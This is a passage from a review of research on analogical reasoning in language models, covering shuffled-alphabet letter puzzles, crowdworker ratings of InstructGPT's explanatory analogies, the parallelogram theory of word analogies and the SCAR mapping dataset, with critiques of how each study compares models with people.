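Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had noticed a likely reason. In many of the 18 problems, the correct story follows the original almost sentence by sentence, and the wrong one does not. When they reworded the correct stories to remove this likeness, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. They also found that GPT-4 got all 18 problems right when the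 correct story came first but only 13 when it came second, while the order made no difference for people.

Problem difficulty also usually differed between models and people. When Inani and colleagues compared scores problem by problem, they found a clear correlation with people only for GPT-4o-mini without hints (0.53). Llama 3.1 70B had the highest scores but the weakest match with people. Two solvers can reach 85% in different ways, possibly including memory, since the stories were first published in 1993.

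### The case for GPT-3

The dispute about memory began with the paper by Webb and colleagues that reported GPT-3's SAT result. Besides word pairs and stories, they used two kinds of abstract puzzle. In a letter-string puzzle, the solver sees one string of letters change and must change another in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. In a digit matrix, the solver fills a gap in a grid. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a gap, the answer is 6.

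GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on the letter strings and of 40 students on the matrices, though the best student got every matrix right. On four sets of word pairs, it matched or beat people on three and did slightly worse on the fourth. Students were clearly better than GPT-3 with the stories. When the two stories came from different subjects, GPT-3 did not reliably beat guessing, although GPT-4 did better in early trials.

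Webb and colleagues also found that the kinds of letter-string puzzle that were hard for students tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.70. They concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, one that appeared without training on such problems. Their best evidence was the digit matrices, which they had invented for the study.

The researchers also gave GPT-3 Gick and Holyoak's tumour problem. Given only the problem, GPT-3 proposed injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. Given the story about the general first, it proposed using several weak rays and correctly matched the army to the rays. When the prompt also contained two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 missed the connection until the researchers told it to consider what it had read, much as the students in the 1980 study had. The tumour problem is famous, so GPT-3's training data very probably included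 the solution, yet GPT-3 didn't offer it when given the problem alone.

### Changing the alphabet

Letter-string puzzles date from the 1980s, and many web pages discuss them. In *Response* (2024, first posted in 2023), Hodel and West objected that nobody could rule out that GPT-3 had learned from such pages. They borrowed a method from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), keeping the rules of a familiar task but changing its usual conditions. An example is adding in base 9, where 7 + 5 makes 13. Anyone who understands carrying can adapt, but memorised sums don't help. In that earlier study, models usually beat chance on the changed tasks but did worse than on the originals.

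Hodel and West shuffled the 26 letters into a new order that starts x y l k w b f z t and later runs q a h v g m. Some of their puzzles also skip a letter. In one puzzle with this alphabet, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way.

1. Compare the first two strings. The letters q, a and h stay the same, and v becomes m.
2. Find v and m in the new alphabet. The order there is v, g, m, so the last letter has moved forward two places.
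3. Put the change in general terms: keep the first three letters and move the last one forward two places.
4. Match the strings by position, so that f plays the part of v.
5. Move forward two places from f. The order is f, z, t, so the answer is k w b t.

Wrong answers to this puzzle can come from quite different mistakes.

| Answer | A likely way of reaching it |
|---|---|
| k w b t | The intended rule |
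| k w b m | Replacing the last letter with m, which also fits the example |
| k w b z | Moving one place instead of two |
| k w b h | Moving two places in the ordinary alphabet |

Only k w b h suggests that the solver fell back on the familiar alphabet. The answer k w b m follows a valid but less general rule, and k w b z shows the right idea with a counting error. A score that marks all three as wrong can't show which mistake a model tends to make.

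With both changes in place, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in four of the six types. It did better on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting letters, where the puzzle already contains every letter of the answer. The 121 students who took the test did about as well as on the original puzzles. Hodel and West inferred that GPT-3's earlier success came from its training text. They also argued that comparisons with people show less than they seem to, since adults would outscore children on these puzzles and no one would conclude that children can't reason.

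Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, shuffled the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also made alphabets out of symbols. Across all versions, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. The human scores hardly changed from one alphabet to another, while the models' scores fell, most steeply with symbols. The models seemed to follow the instructions, since GPT-4 was almost always right when asked for the letter before or after a given one in a new alphabet.

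People in this study also beat GPT-3 on the ordinary alphabet, the reverse of what Webb and colleagues had found. GPT-3's scores were similar in the two studies, so the results reversed because the human scores differed. "Human level" on these puzzles depends a good deal on who takes part and how the researchers prepare them.

In their longer paper, Lewis and Mitchell added complications such as reversing the second string. These puzzles were hard for both people and GPT-4, which scored 36% and 27% respectively with one complication. In the digit matrices, replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4, which is hard to explain if it relied on remembered number patterns. But when the gap could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the bottom right, GPT-4 fell from 81% to 48%, while people rose from 72% to 77%. Moving the gap may have hurt GPT-4 so much because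 a gap at the end is the next item in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict.

### Reasoning or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. In the worked puzzle, the solver has to count along a list in steps 2 and 5, and the language models of the time were bad at counting. A solver could understand the analogy and still get the wrong answer by miscounting.

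To separate the two skills, the researchers used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short computer programs. They neither told it to use programs nor mentioned the positions of letters. In the worked puzzle, GPT-4 wrote code that replaced each letter with its position in the shuffled alphabet (counting from zero), so q a h v became 12, 13, 14, 15 and the new last letter, m, became 17. It then worked out the rule and answered correctly. Overall, this version did about as well as people. It did equally well with a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers had just made up, so it can't have relied on having seen Hodel and West's published puzzles.

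In the journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) added a control in which they told the version of GPT-4 that could run code not to do so. It scored 22.5%, close to the 21.7% for GPT-4 without code, so its higher score with code came from running the code. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped somewhat, but it still scored below humans. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

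The same thing happened on a small scale with one type of puzzle, in which GPT-4 had to continue a sequence after skipping a letter. It got nine out of ten wrong, each time treating the letters as neighbours instead of using code to measure the gap. In the tenth, it ran the code and got the answer right.

Lewis and Mitchell disagreed, arguing that a solver needs to know only what "next" means in the alphabet on the page, not that b is the sixth letter. Douglas Hofstadter, who invented these puzzles, and Mitchell intended them to involve no arithmetic. Turning letters into numbers also replaces an unfamiliar order with the familiar order of numbers. Webb and colleagues accept this point but answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them in familiar terms, which is much of what analogy is for.

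The control experiment is strong evidence that difficulty with counting hurt GPT-4's performance on these puzzles. That difficulty also fits with GPT-4's near-perfect naming of neighbouring letters, because naming the letter after v is easier than working out how far apart v and m are. But it doesn't explain why GPT-4 did worse when the gap in the digit matrices was moved, or why the order of two stories mattered. Those failures suggest that GPT-4 could compare relations but was easily disrupted by a problem's layout.

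### Children and secret codes

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, made the puzzles easy enough for children aged seven to nine. Five puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, five used Greek letters and five used a list of keyboard symbols, which the researchers described to the children as a secret code. In the list, ! comes right after % and # comes right after ^, so if @ % changes to @ !, then ! ^ should change to ! #.

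| Solver | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scored much higher than the children on puzzles that used the ordinary alphabet, but much lower on puzzles that used symbols. The children had never learned an order for the symbols either, yet they did just as well with them as with the alphabet.

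Stevenson and colleagues checked whether the models struggled because they couldn't work out the positions of items in the lists. This seemed to be part of the problem. Most models were worse at finding the letter two places away than the adjacent one, and Llama had difficulty with the symbols generally. However, Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring items well in all three lists, and its analogy score still dropped by a third. None of the models had trouble with rules such as doubling the last item, which a solver can apply without knowing the order.

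The comparison wasn't quite even. The children, all from one Dutch school, could take their time, but the researchers limited each model's answer to ten tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room to work anything out. Given the results with GPT-4, that limit probably made a difference. The models also had small advantages. They received a worked example that the people did not, and they could see their earlier puzzles and answers, as people can remember theirs. The study shows that these models' immediate answers depended heavily on a familiar alphabet, but it leaves open how well they could have done with longer answers.

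### Newer models on the same puzzles

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on puzzles using Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet. Each model attempted 600 puzzles with neighbouring letters and 600 with letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
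| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

GPT-4 scored 21.7% on the same kinds of puzzle without code. GPT-5.4 almost never fails, so the claim that language models cannot do these puzzles is out of date, although results from the other four models show that not all recent models succeed. At the lowest setting for how much it reasons before answering, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% with neighbouring letters, ten points below its best. This is consistent with the view that earlier models needed more space to work through the puzzles, but GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-4 in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

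However, Hodel and West published the shuffled alphabet with their puzzles in 2023, and later papers reprinted it, so models from 2026 may have trained on it. GLM-5.3's low score suggests that exposure alone is not enough to solve the puzzles, but a new shuffle would have been a better test and would have taken almost no effort.

Some of the low scores may also reflect the marking, because Long and colleagues accepted only the keyed answer. Several models did worst at repairing a sequence with a wrong letter, where Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7% on the wider gap. These problems often allow a second reading. In an example from Lewis and Mitchell in the ordinary alphabet, b f g h i becomes e f g h i, and the solver has to change h i r k l in the same way. The keyed answer repairs the sequence to h i j k l, but replacing the first letter with e, as the example does, gives e i r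 k l. Webb and colleagues examined GPT-4's ten errors on repairs with the wider gap and found that all ten followed a valid rule of this kind. The newer models may have done the same, and a breakdown of their errors would show whether they did.

Long and colleagues quote a human score of 51.5% for the wider gap, and four of the five models beat it. That score comes from Webb and colleagues' online participants, who first saw an example that did not use the new alphabet. Hodel and West's students had done about as well on such puzzles as on ordinary ones, perhaps because their example did use it. Qwen3.8-27B might not outscore better-prepared people.

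### From letter puzzles to explanations

GPT-5.4's scores are good evidence that a language model can take a relation from one example and apply it to symbols in an unfamiliar order. Word association can't account for this, because hardly any ordinary text uses an alphabet in which t comes two places after f. Gentner calls this part of analogical reasoning mapping, and these puzzles test it in about its simplest form, where one relation carries over and the letters pair off by position.

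Someone who explains the atom by analogy has to do several things that these puzzles leave out. They have to think of a source, such as the solar system, whereas the puzzle prints the source next to the target. Webb and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 had no memory of particular past events to search for a useful case, and that all their tests took place within a single prompt. Letter puzzles also don't invite false inferences, like the one that electrons attract each other, because an alphabet has no properties beyond its order.

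Pairing the parts correctly may not be enough to make an analogy useful. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 a problem from a study of children. The task was to move gumballs to a bowl that is out of reach, and it came with a story about a genie who moves jewels between bottles. GPT-3 could list the main correspondences when asked, but its solutions were elaborate and physically absurd, probably because it had too little knowledge of how objects behave.

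The puzzles also don't require an explanation for a reader. When GPT-4 answered correctly using code, it usually described the rule accurately, but describing how a letter moves is much easier than telling a pupil where the comparison between planets and electrons fails. GPT-4's failures without code are also weak evidence of how well it could explain an atom, because comparing a nucleus to the sun doesn't involve counting along a shuffled alphabet.

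## How people rate the analogies that models write

Explanatory analogies have no answer key, so people have to judge how good they are. In 2022, Bhavya and colleagues paid people to rate more than a thousand analogies by InstructGPT, in what seems to have been the first study of how well a language model writes explanatory analogies. Readers approved of the model's analogies about as often as those by people when the model chose its own source, but the model did noticeably worse when the researchers supplied the source.

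### How the study worked

Bhavya and colleagues started with the ten standard science analogies from Turney's work. They worded the request in seven ways and judged the answers themselves. For the atom, six of the seven wordings produced the solar system, and for the mind, all seven produced a computer. Three wordings produced a less standard analogy, comparing bacterial mutation to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people whisper it down a line. Depending on the wording, 3 to 6 of the ten sources matched the answer key, and 6 to 10 were "valid", meaning the analogy was widely known or came with a sensible justification.

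The main study also needed analogies written by people, so the researchers searched homework-help sites such as Chegg and Study.com for questions that asked for one. They extracted 148 analogies about 109 high-school science concepts from 75 questions and their answers. One compares ligase, an enzyme that joins pieces of DNA, to a sewing machine. A typical prompt for source finding was "Using an analogy, explain ligase", and one for the explanation task was "Explain how ligase is analogous to a sewing machine."

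The researchers used five prompt wordings for source finding and seven for explanation, and ran each on four sizes of InstructGPT, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. This produced about 31,000 texts, which were too many to read, so for the human ratings they randomly picked 42 concepts for source finding and 21 of those for explanation, and kept only the texts generated at temperature zero. That left 770 different texts for source finding and 576 for explanation. Adding 61 of the human analogies brought the total to 1,407.

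The raters were 17 workers in the United States, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk after a screening test. In one test question, they had to choose a good analogy for NADH, a molecule that helps cells release energy. The best option compared it to a battery that stores energy until it is needed. A tempting wrong option compared it to a blood vessel carrying oxygen.

In the main study, three workers read each text. They saw a short definition of the concept, could look things up online, and judged whether the text contained a meaningful analogy for it, answering yes, no or can't decide. The study used the majority answer. Workers agreed moderately well about source finding and less well about explanation.

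### What the raters approved

The table gives the share of texts that the workers judged meaningful.

| Task | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source finding, 42 concepts | 1.90% | 15.61% | 48.29% | 70.05% | 66.67% |
| Source finding, 21 shared concepts | 0% | 12.0% | 47.0% | 66.99% | 71.88% |
| Explanation task, same 21 concepts | 8.97% | 29.05% | 38.46% | 53.79% | 71.88% |

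The largest model produced a meaningful analogy of its own more than two-thirds of the time, while the smallest almost never did. The low scores also show that the workers clearly weren't approving everything they saw. Deliberately mismatched analogies would have been a better check, but Bhavya and colleagues did not include any.

In source finding, the largest model scores three points higher than people on the full set of concepts and five points lower on the smaller set. Neither gap means much, because the human scores come from so few analogies. There are at most 61, so the human score of 71.88% must be 23 out of 32. "Human level" is a fair description of the result if "human" refers to people who answer homework questions on the web. Bhavya and colleagues noticed grammatical mistakes in some of the human analogies and suggest that science teachers might have scored higher.

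The 18-point gap in the explanation task depends on the same 32 human analogies. The model's 53.79% corresponds to 78 of 145 texts. If the texts were independent and there were no real difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. But up to seven of the model's answers concern the same concept, so the texts aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The evidence for the drop from 67% to 54% between the model's own two scores is a little stronger because it includes more texts, but those texts aren't independent either.

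The workers gave one verdict on the whole text, so what they were rating is also in some doubt. A reader who likes the source may forgive a thin explanation. The smallest model's score rose from 0% to 9% when it received a source, and Bhavya and colleagues suggest that a few of its texts passed just by repeating the prompt, as in "ligase is like a sewing machine". If a text can pass without explaining anything, a score on the explanation task partly reflects how good the supplied source was.

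### Does the wording of the request matter?

Bhavya and colleagues conclude that prompts work better as instructions than as questions. "Using an analogy, explain ligase" did better than "What analogy is used to explain ligase?", and the best wordings in both tasks contained some form of the word "analogy". But this conclusion is based on scores from a program that measured how closely each text resembled the human answers, because the researchers could not have people read all 31,000 texts. The differences were also small. In source finding, the best instruction scored 0.462 and the question scored 0.427.

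When they judged the ten standard analogies themselves, questions did better than instructions. The three questions they tried produced 9, 10 and 10 valid analogies out of ten. The four instructions produced between 6 and 9, and the plainest, "Explain X using an analogy", did worst. Ten concepts are too few to show that questions are better, and the wordings differed in other ways too, but these human judgments showed no advantage for instructions. In the explanation task, questions also tended to get shorter replies, which may have looked less like the human answers without being worse analogies.

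When the researchers simulated a typing error by replacing one letter in the target's name with a random one, the resemblance scores fell by only about 3 to 7%. Higher temperatures also generally lowered the scores a little, though in at least one case the more random setting gave the better analogy.

One prompt compared the way a frog breathes to blowing up a balloon. The comparison is good because a frog pushes air into its lungs, whereas people draw air in by expanding the chest. At temperature zero, InstructGPT left out the frog and described what happens when "you" breathe in, mentioning the "rubber of your lungs". Rubber is an attribute of the balloon, and under Gentner's rules, an analogy should not carry over such attributes. The high-temperature version kept the frog and matched the pressure in the balloon to the pressure in the lungs.

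### How the analogies failed

The workers also had to explain their verdicts. Bhavya and colleagues identified three kinds of error from the reasons workers gave for rejecting a text. These errors often occurred together.

In many cases the model defined the concept, gave an example of it or wrote something circular instead of an analogy. One text included "The b-lymphocytes are similar to the white blood cells", which compares B-lymphocytes to the category they belong to.

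Other texts were about the wrong concept or described the target concept incorrectly. When asked about a computer mouse, a model wrote about the rodent. The prompts put every concept in lower case, and only the larger models recognised "nadh" as an abbreviation. The more troublesome texts in this group looked right but contained false statements about the science, which a learner would have trouble noticing.

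Finally, some texts did make a comparison, but the source or explanation was faulty. One said "A molecule of DNA is like a drop of water" because it has a specific shape and size and can carry genetic instructions. A drop of water carries no instructions, so the source lacks the one property that matters about DNA. The sentence has the form of an analogy and reads smoothly, like the chatbot's tug-of-war explanation of the Morse curve.

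Bhavya and colleagues did not count how often each error occurred for each model and task. Those counts would help to explain why the largest model scored lower in the explanation task. It may have mostly got the biology wrong, which would be a problem of knowledge, or it may have known the facts but paired them badly, which would be a problem of mapping.

### Why explaining a given pair scored lower

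Bhavya and colleagues suggest that memory may explain the difference. A model asked for any analogy for the atom can repeat the one that appeared most often in its training data. The pairing of ligase with a sewing machine probably appeared there rarely or never, so a model asked about it has to work out the correspondences. If so, the explanation task requires more analogical reasoning, and the lower score shows how much of the model's success in source finding came from recall. The researchers say that testing this possibility would take further work.

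Free choice of the source could produce the same drop even if memory plays no part. Suppose a concept has ten reasonable sources and a model can explain five of them well. If someone else picks the source at random, the model succeeds half the time. If the model picks, it can succeed every time with the same ability to explain, as long as it can roughly tell which sources it explains well. Choosing a source one can explain is a legitimate part of making an analogy, so on this reading the higher score in source finding reflects a real skill.

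The supplied sources may also have been poor. They came from the homework-help answers, and the workers rejected 28% of the human analogies for these 21 concepts. Some of those rejections will have been for bad writing, but others were presumably because the source didn't suit the target. A model given an unsuitable source could hardly write a convincing explanation of it, and would be marked as failing if it honestly said that the two things were not much alike.

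Supplying the source helped the two smallest models and hurt the two largest, which fits the memory and free-choice explanations equally well. Larger models remember more analogies and lose more when they can't use them, but a model also has to be fairly capable before it benefits from choosing its own source. A better test would let a model choose among several sources that are unlikely to appear with the target on the web. If its explanations improved when it could choose, memory could not be the reason.

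The human baseline has a more basic flaw. The 71.88% in both rows of the table comes from the same set of human analogies, used as the baseline for both source finding and explanation. The people who wrote them on the homework sites were mostly answering requests to create an analogy, so they had chosen their own sources. Bhavya and colleagues don't say whether any of the questions named a source, and they didn't ask people to explain the 21 pairs.

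InstructGPT explained comparisons that people had thought of, while the people it was compared with explained their own. Someone who thought of comparing ligase to a sewing machine already had a reason for doing so, but another person asked to explain the comparison might struggle just as the model did. The finding that InstructGPT explained analogies less well than people is therefore unreliable. The study does show that the model did worse with sources that people chose than with its own, but nobody knows whether people would also do worse with sources they didn't choose.

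### Is there a newer version of the experiment?

No published study appears to have repeated this design with models from 2025 or 2026. Bhavya's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Long-form analogy extraction, generation, and evaluation with large language models*, restates the InstructGPT results and then addresses other goals, such as writing analogies suited to a pupil's school grade.

Several recent studies come close to comparing how people rate analogies written by models and by humans. Barakat and Kochmar had seven graduate students in AI and business rate 45 pairings, covering 15 concepts with three possible sources each. The students scored coherence, the soundness of the mapping and how well the analogy would help a learner, which is more informative than a single yes or no. But these ratings were used to check a model judge's scores, not to compare models with human writers. The physics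 study by Sirnoorkar and colleagues included analogies from both students and chatbots, but it concentrated on how often each used them. *ANVIL* (2026), which describes a system that prepares analogies and videos for lecturers, reports generally favourable opinions from experts. The system's model judge passed 88% of 50 generated analogies for covering the concept and 92% for consistent mapping.

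InstructGPT is several generations old, and today's best models would very likely beat its 70%. Raters asked only whether an analogy is meaningful might well say yes to nearly all of the newer models' analogies, in which case the question would not separate good analogies from adequate ones. A useful repeat would need to ask a stricter question and have people explain the same pairs as the models.

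### One-word analogies and the parallelogram model

A newer comparison between people and models uses a much smaller kind of analogy. In open completion, the solver sees "answer is to riddle as key is to" and supplies any word. The solver has no options to choose from, and other people rate how good the reply is instead of researchers checking it against a set answer. The task is somewhere between solving and generation, because most of the analogy is given and the reply is only one word, but several replies may be good.

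Psychologists have a geometrical theory of how these analogies work, which David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed in 1973. It treats each word as a point in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. A relation is then the step from one point to another. To complete "A is to B as C is to D", the solver takes the step that leads from A to B and makes the same step from C:

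D = B − A + C

The four points form a parallelogram, which gives the model its name. For example, "king is to queen as man is to" can be completed in a space with just two dimensions, royalty and gender, where king is at (9, 1), queen at (9, 8) and man at (2, 1). The step from king to queen is (0, 7). The same step from man leads to (2, 8), which is low on royalty and has the same gender value as queen, so the nearest word should be "woman".

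Rumelhart and Abrahamson tried this with a small set of animal names. Interest revived decades later, when computer scientists built word vectors with hundreds of dimensions from how words occur together in text. Nobody had trained these vectors on analogies, but the king and queen sum came out very close to "woman".

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, tested whether the parallelogram model describes how people complete analogies. They collected completions from 486 people, about 30 for each question, and ranked the entire vocabulary by closeness to the point that the parallelogram predicts. A good theory should place people's answers near the top. They compared this ranking with one from a rule that ignores the first pair and ranks words by closeness to the third word. In "answer is to riddle as key is to", this rule can find "lock" just because "lock" is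 close to "key".

The parallelogram predicted the most common human answer about as well as the simple rule did, but the simple rule did better over the full range of answers. With GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the simple rule gave the better rank to 57% of the human answers that the two rules ranked differently. This might mean that people often fall back on word association, or that a rushed online task encourages them to.

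To avoid that problem, Peterson and colleagues had other people rate how similar the relations were in two word pairs. The parallelogram predicted these ratings well for some relations, such as worker and tool (farmer and tractor), but poorly for synonyms and opposites. The reason is fairly clear for synonyms. "Car" and "auto" are almost at the same point, so the step between them is tiny and its direction means little.

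The ratings also broke rules that any distance in such a space must obey. One rule is that the distance between two steps is the same in either order, but people's ratings sometimes depended on the order. They rated the similarity of the relations 4.76 out of 7 when they saw "angry : smile" before "exhausted : run", but 2.36 in the reverse order. Peterson and colleagues suggest that readers settle on one relation for the first pair and then look for it in the second. Those who start from "angry : smile" may think of something people in that state don't want to do, which also fits "exhausted : run". Those who start from "exhausted : run" may think of running as the cause of the exhaustion, but smiling doesn't cause anger. Order had a clear effect in 75 of 500 comparisons, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

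Distances must also satisfy the triangle inequality, so if one point is near a second and the second is near a third, the first and third can't be far apart. But "nurse is to patient as mother is to baby" and "mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole" are both good analogies, while "nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole" is not. The first works because a mother cares for her baby, and the second because she is its parent. The researchers wrote twelve such sets, and people's ratings clearly violated the inequality in nine of them. A model that gives each pair a single fixed step can't reproduce this.

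### Six newer models on the same problems

The 2020 result left open whether the parallelogram is a poor account of analogy or people are just poor at producing analogies on demand. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave 846 of the same problems to six language models, 40 times each with four different wordings, and compared the answers with those that Peterson and colleagues had collected.

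The researchers also recruited 390 people to rate the completed analogies for 588 of the problems. Each person scored about a hundred analogies from 1 to 7 on how similar the second relation was to the first. The researchers dropped any answer that only one person or only one model had given. They averaged the ratings for each problem, giving more weight to more frequent answers. The table shows how far each model scored above or below people.

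| Model | All answers | Most common answers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +0.18 | No clear difference |
| o4-mini | +0.17 | No clear difference |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.15 | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.13 | No clear difference |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | No clear difference | −0.10 |

Five of the six models scored slightly higher than people on average. The largest gap was 0.18 points, or 3% of the range of the 1-to-7 scale. This gap disappeared when the comparison included only the most common answer to each problem, and two of the models then scored slightly lower than people.

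People's averages were lower because their answers varied more. The most common answer to a problem made up 64% of people's answers and 85% of the models'. Suppose the common answers are rated 5.5 on average and all the others 4.7, whoever gives them. People would then average 5.21 and models 5.38, a gap of 0.17 due only to the models' consistency, although neither is better at finding a good answer.

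Some of that consistency comes from the set-up. For the four open models, Liu and colleagues used a setting that removes the least likely words before the model picks one, which excludes some odd answers. The human answers came from about 30 different people per problem, each offered $1.50 for a session of 60 analogies meant to take 15 minutes. At 15 seconds per analogy, some answers were likely to be weak. The average person in a hurry did a little worse than the models, which is little evidence of what a person could do with more time. The human average in the InstructGPT study raises a similar question because it also mixes careful writers with careless ones.

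The models sometimes produced a word that raters scored higher than any answer from the human sample. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to", raters gave the models' answer "shock" 6.38 and the best human answer, "chaos", 5.62. Of 1,869 rated answers that only models gave, 217 (12%) scored higher than the best human answer to the same problem. With only eight to ten raters for each analogy, some of those higher scores will be due to chance. A fair comparison would also need the number of human-only answers that scored higher than every model's answer.

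In other cases, people and models gave different answers that raters liked about equally. For example, people tended to complete "infancy is to cradle as childhood is to" with a bed, while models tended to choose a playground or a swing.

Liu and colleagues then compared the parallelogram with the simpler rule, closeness to C. Closeness to C was still better overall at predicting which words people and models would produce, but it did not predict which answers raters preferred. A model's lead over people in the ratings tended to be larger on problems where its answers fitted the parallelogram better than theirs, and slightly smaller where its answers were closer to C. Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what makes a word analogy good, even if people often fail to produce analogies that fit it.

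This is a sensible way to reconcile the two studies, but the evidence for it is modest. Even after Liu and colleagues adjusted the GloVe vectors to make parallelograms fit better, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings was only 0.24, up from 0.16. The adjustment also doesn't help with the example of the nurse, the mother and the frog, because each pair of words still has a single difference vector.

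Raters also tended to prefer the more obvious reading of an analogy. For "diary is to person as biography is to", they favoured "author" over "subject", though a diary is both by a person and about that person. For "sing is to dirge as cook is to", they preferred "meal" to "feast", though "feast" keeps the relation more exactly because a dirge is a particular kind of song. Liu and colleagues think this preference makes the ratings understate how often the models are right. Yet models also had a larger advantage over people when they used rarer words, so it is unclear whether the raters' preferences favour models or people overall.

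## Experiments that test finding, mapping and choosing separately

A single verdict on a whole analogy, like those in the InstructGPT study, can't show which step went wrong. Other researchers do most of the steps for the model and score only the one left for it to do. In these experiments, models released between 2022 and 2025 were fairly good at pairing parts that someone else had listed, and less reliable at choosing between sources. How well they find sources is harder to judge, because the scores depend so much on which answers the researchers accept.

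### Pairing parts that someone else has listed

*Beneath Surface Similarity* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCAR, a dataset that tests the mapping of whole systems. It contains 400 analogies from 13 fields, with 1,614 pairs of matching parts, or about four per analogy. One compares a camera with an eye. The solver sees the parts of each in scrambled order and must pair film with retina, diaphragm with iris, aperture with pupil, lens with lens, and black paint with choroid (a dark layer inside the eye).

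Yuan and colleagues built SCAR because they doubted that word analogies test whether models compare relations. They had given models four-term problems such as "riverbank is to bridge as floor is to stairs" and, as a separate question, asked which relation the two pairs share (here, "linked by"). When GPT-4 got at least one of the two questions right, it got both right only 60 to 65% of the time, so it often picked the right pair without picking the right relation, or the reverse. They report 99% for people on the same measure, which is hard to accept. People scored 78% and 86% on the two questions, which would allow at most about 90%, and the two scores came from different groups.

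Five undergraduates wrote the SCAR analogies, using guidelines on structure-mapping theory. For ideas, they had a list of websites with science analogies, such as the atom as a miniature solar system. An alignment counts as correct only if every pair in it is correct, so random guessing would succeed about 4% of the time with four parts. GPT-4 correctly aligned 58.5% of the English analogies when it had only the two lists of parts, and 64% when it also had a worked example and background texts. Two graduate students averaged 83%. On a Chinese version of the dataset, GPT-4 scored between 58.5% and 63%, and the students scored 86%. Barakat and Kochmar, who later used SCAR to test newer models, report 62% for GPT-4 and 86% for humans, which fits the Chinese results better than the English ones.

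Some of the pairs don't require much comparison of relations. In the analogy between a camera and an eye, "lens" goes with "lens" because it is the same word, which cuts the possible alignments from 120 to 24. Yuan and colleagues also tried a method that looks only at how similar the words are in meaning. It did badly when it matched each part to its closest partner, since two parts could get the same one, but better when it had to use each part exactly once. Part of any score on SCAR may therefore come from matching similar words and then pairing whatever is left.

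The answer key isn't perfect either. One analogy compares the tide to a lift, pairing the ocean with the platform, the moon with the control panel, "high tide" with "rise" and "ebb and flow" with "decline". "Ebb and flow" means both falling and rising, so a solver could reasonably object to the last pair. This may be one reason even the graduate students scored well below 100%.

Barakat and Kochmar gave the same task to 12 models in 2026. The average score was 65%, and the best was 78%, by Grok-4-Fast. The two weakest models, GPT-4.1-nano and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 46%. They attributed about 11 points of the best score's gain over GPT-4's 2023 result to the newer model and about 5 to a rewritten prompt. The remaining gap between Grok-4-Fast and people is small, and it doesn't mean much because the comparison included only two people. SCAR has been online since 2023, so some of these models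 may have trained on its answers.

All 12 models did slightly worse when they were also given background texts about the two systems, averaging 60%. In 2023, the same kind of text had helped GPT-4. Perhaps newer models already learned about systems such as cameras in training, and the extra text only distracts them. Most of the 12 are small or cheap models and none is among the strongest of late 2026, so current models can probably exceed 78%.

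### Supplying the missing parts

Someone explaining the atom to a class by analogy may know the atom's parts and have chosen the solar system as the source, but they still have to decide which parts of the solar system to use. Barakat and Kochmar tested this step by giving each model the target, the target's parts and the name of the source. For the atom, the model would have to supply the sun, the planets and their orbital distances.

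A program then turned each answer and the matching one in SCAR into vectors and measured how close they were. Answers that scored at least 0.7, where 1 means identical, counted as correct. On average, the models got 30% of the parts right, or 41% with background texts.

The two scores measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that models are twice as good at aligning parts as at producing them.

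| | Aligning given parts | Producing the source's parts |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Both lists of parts | The target's parts and the source's name |
| What the score counts | Analogies with every pair right | Single parts |
| What counts as right | The keyed alignment | Wording close to the one keyed answer |
| Average without background texts | 65% | 30% |

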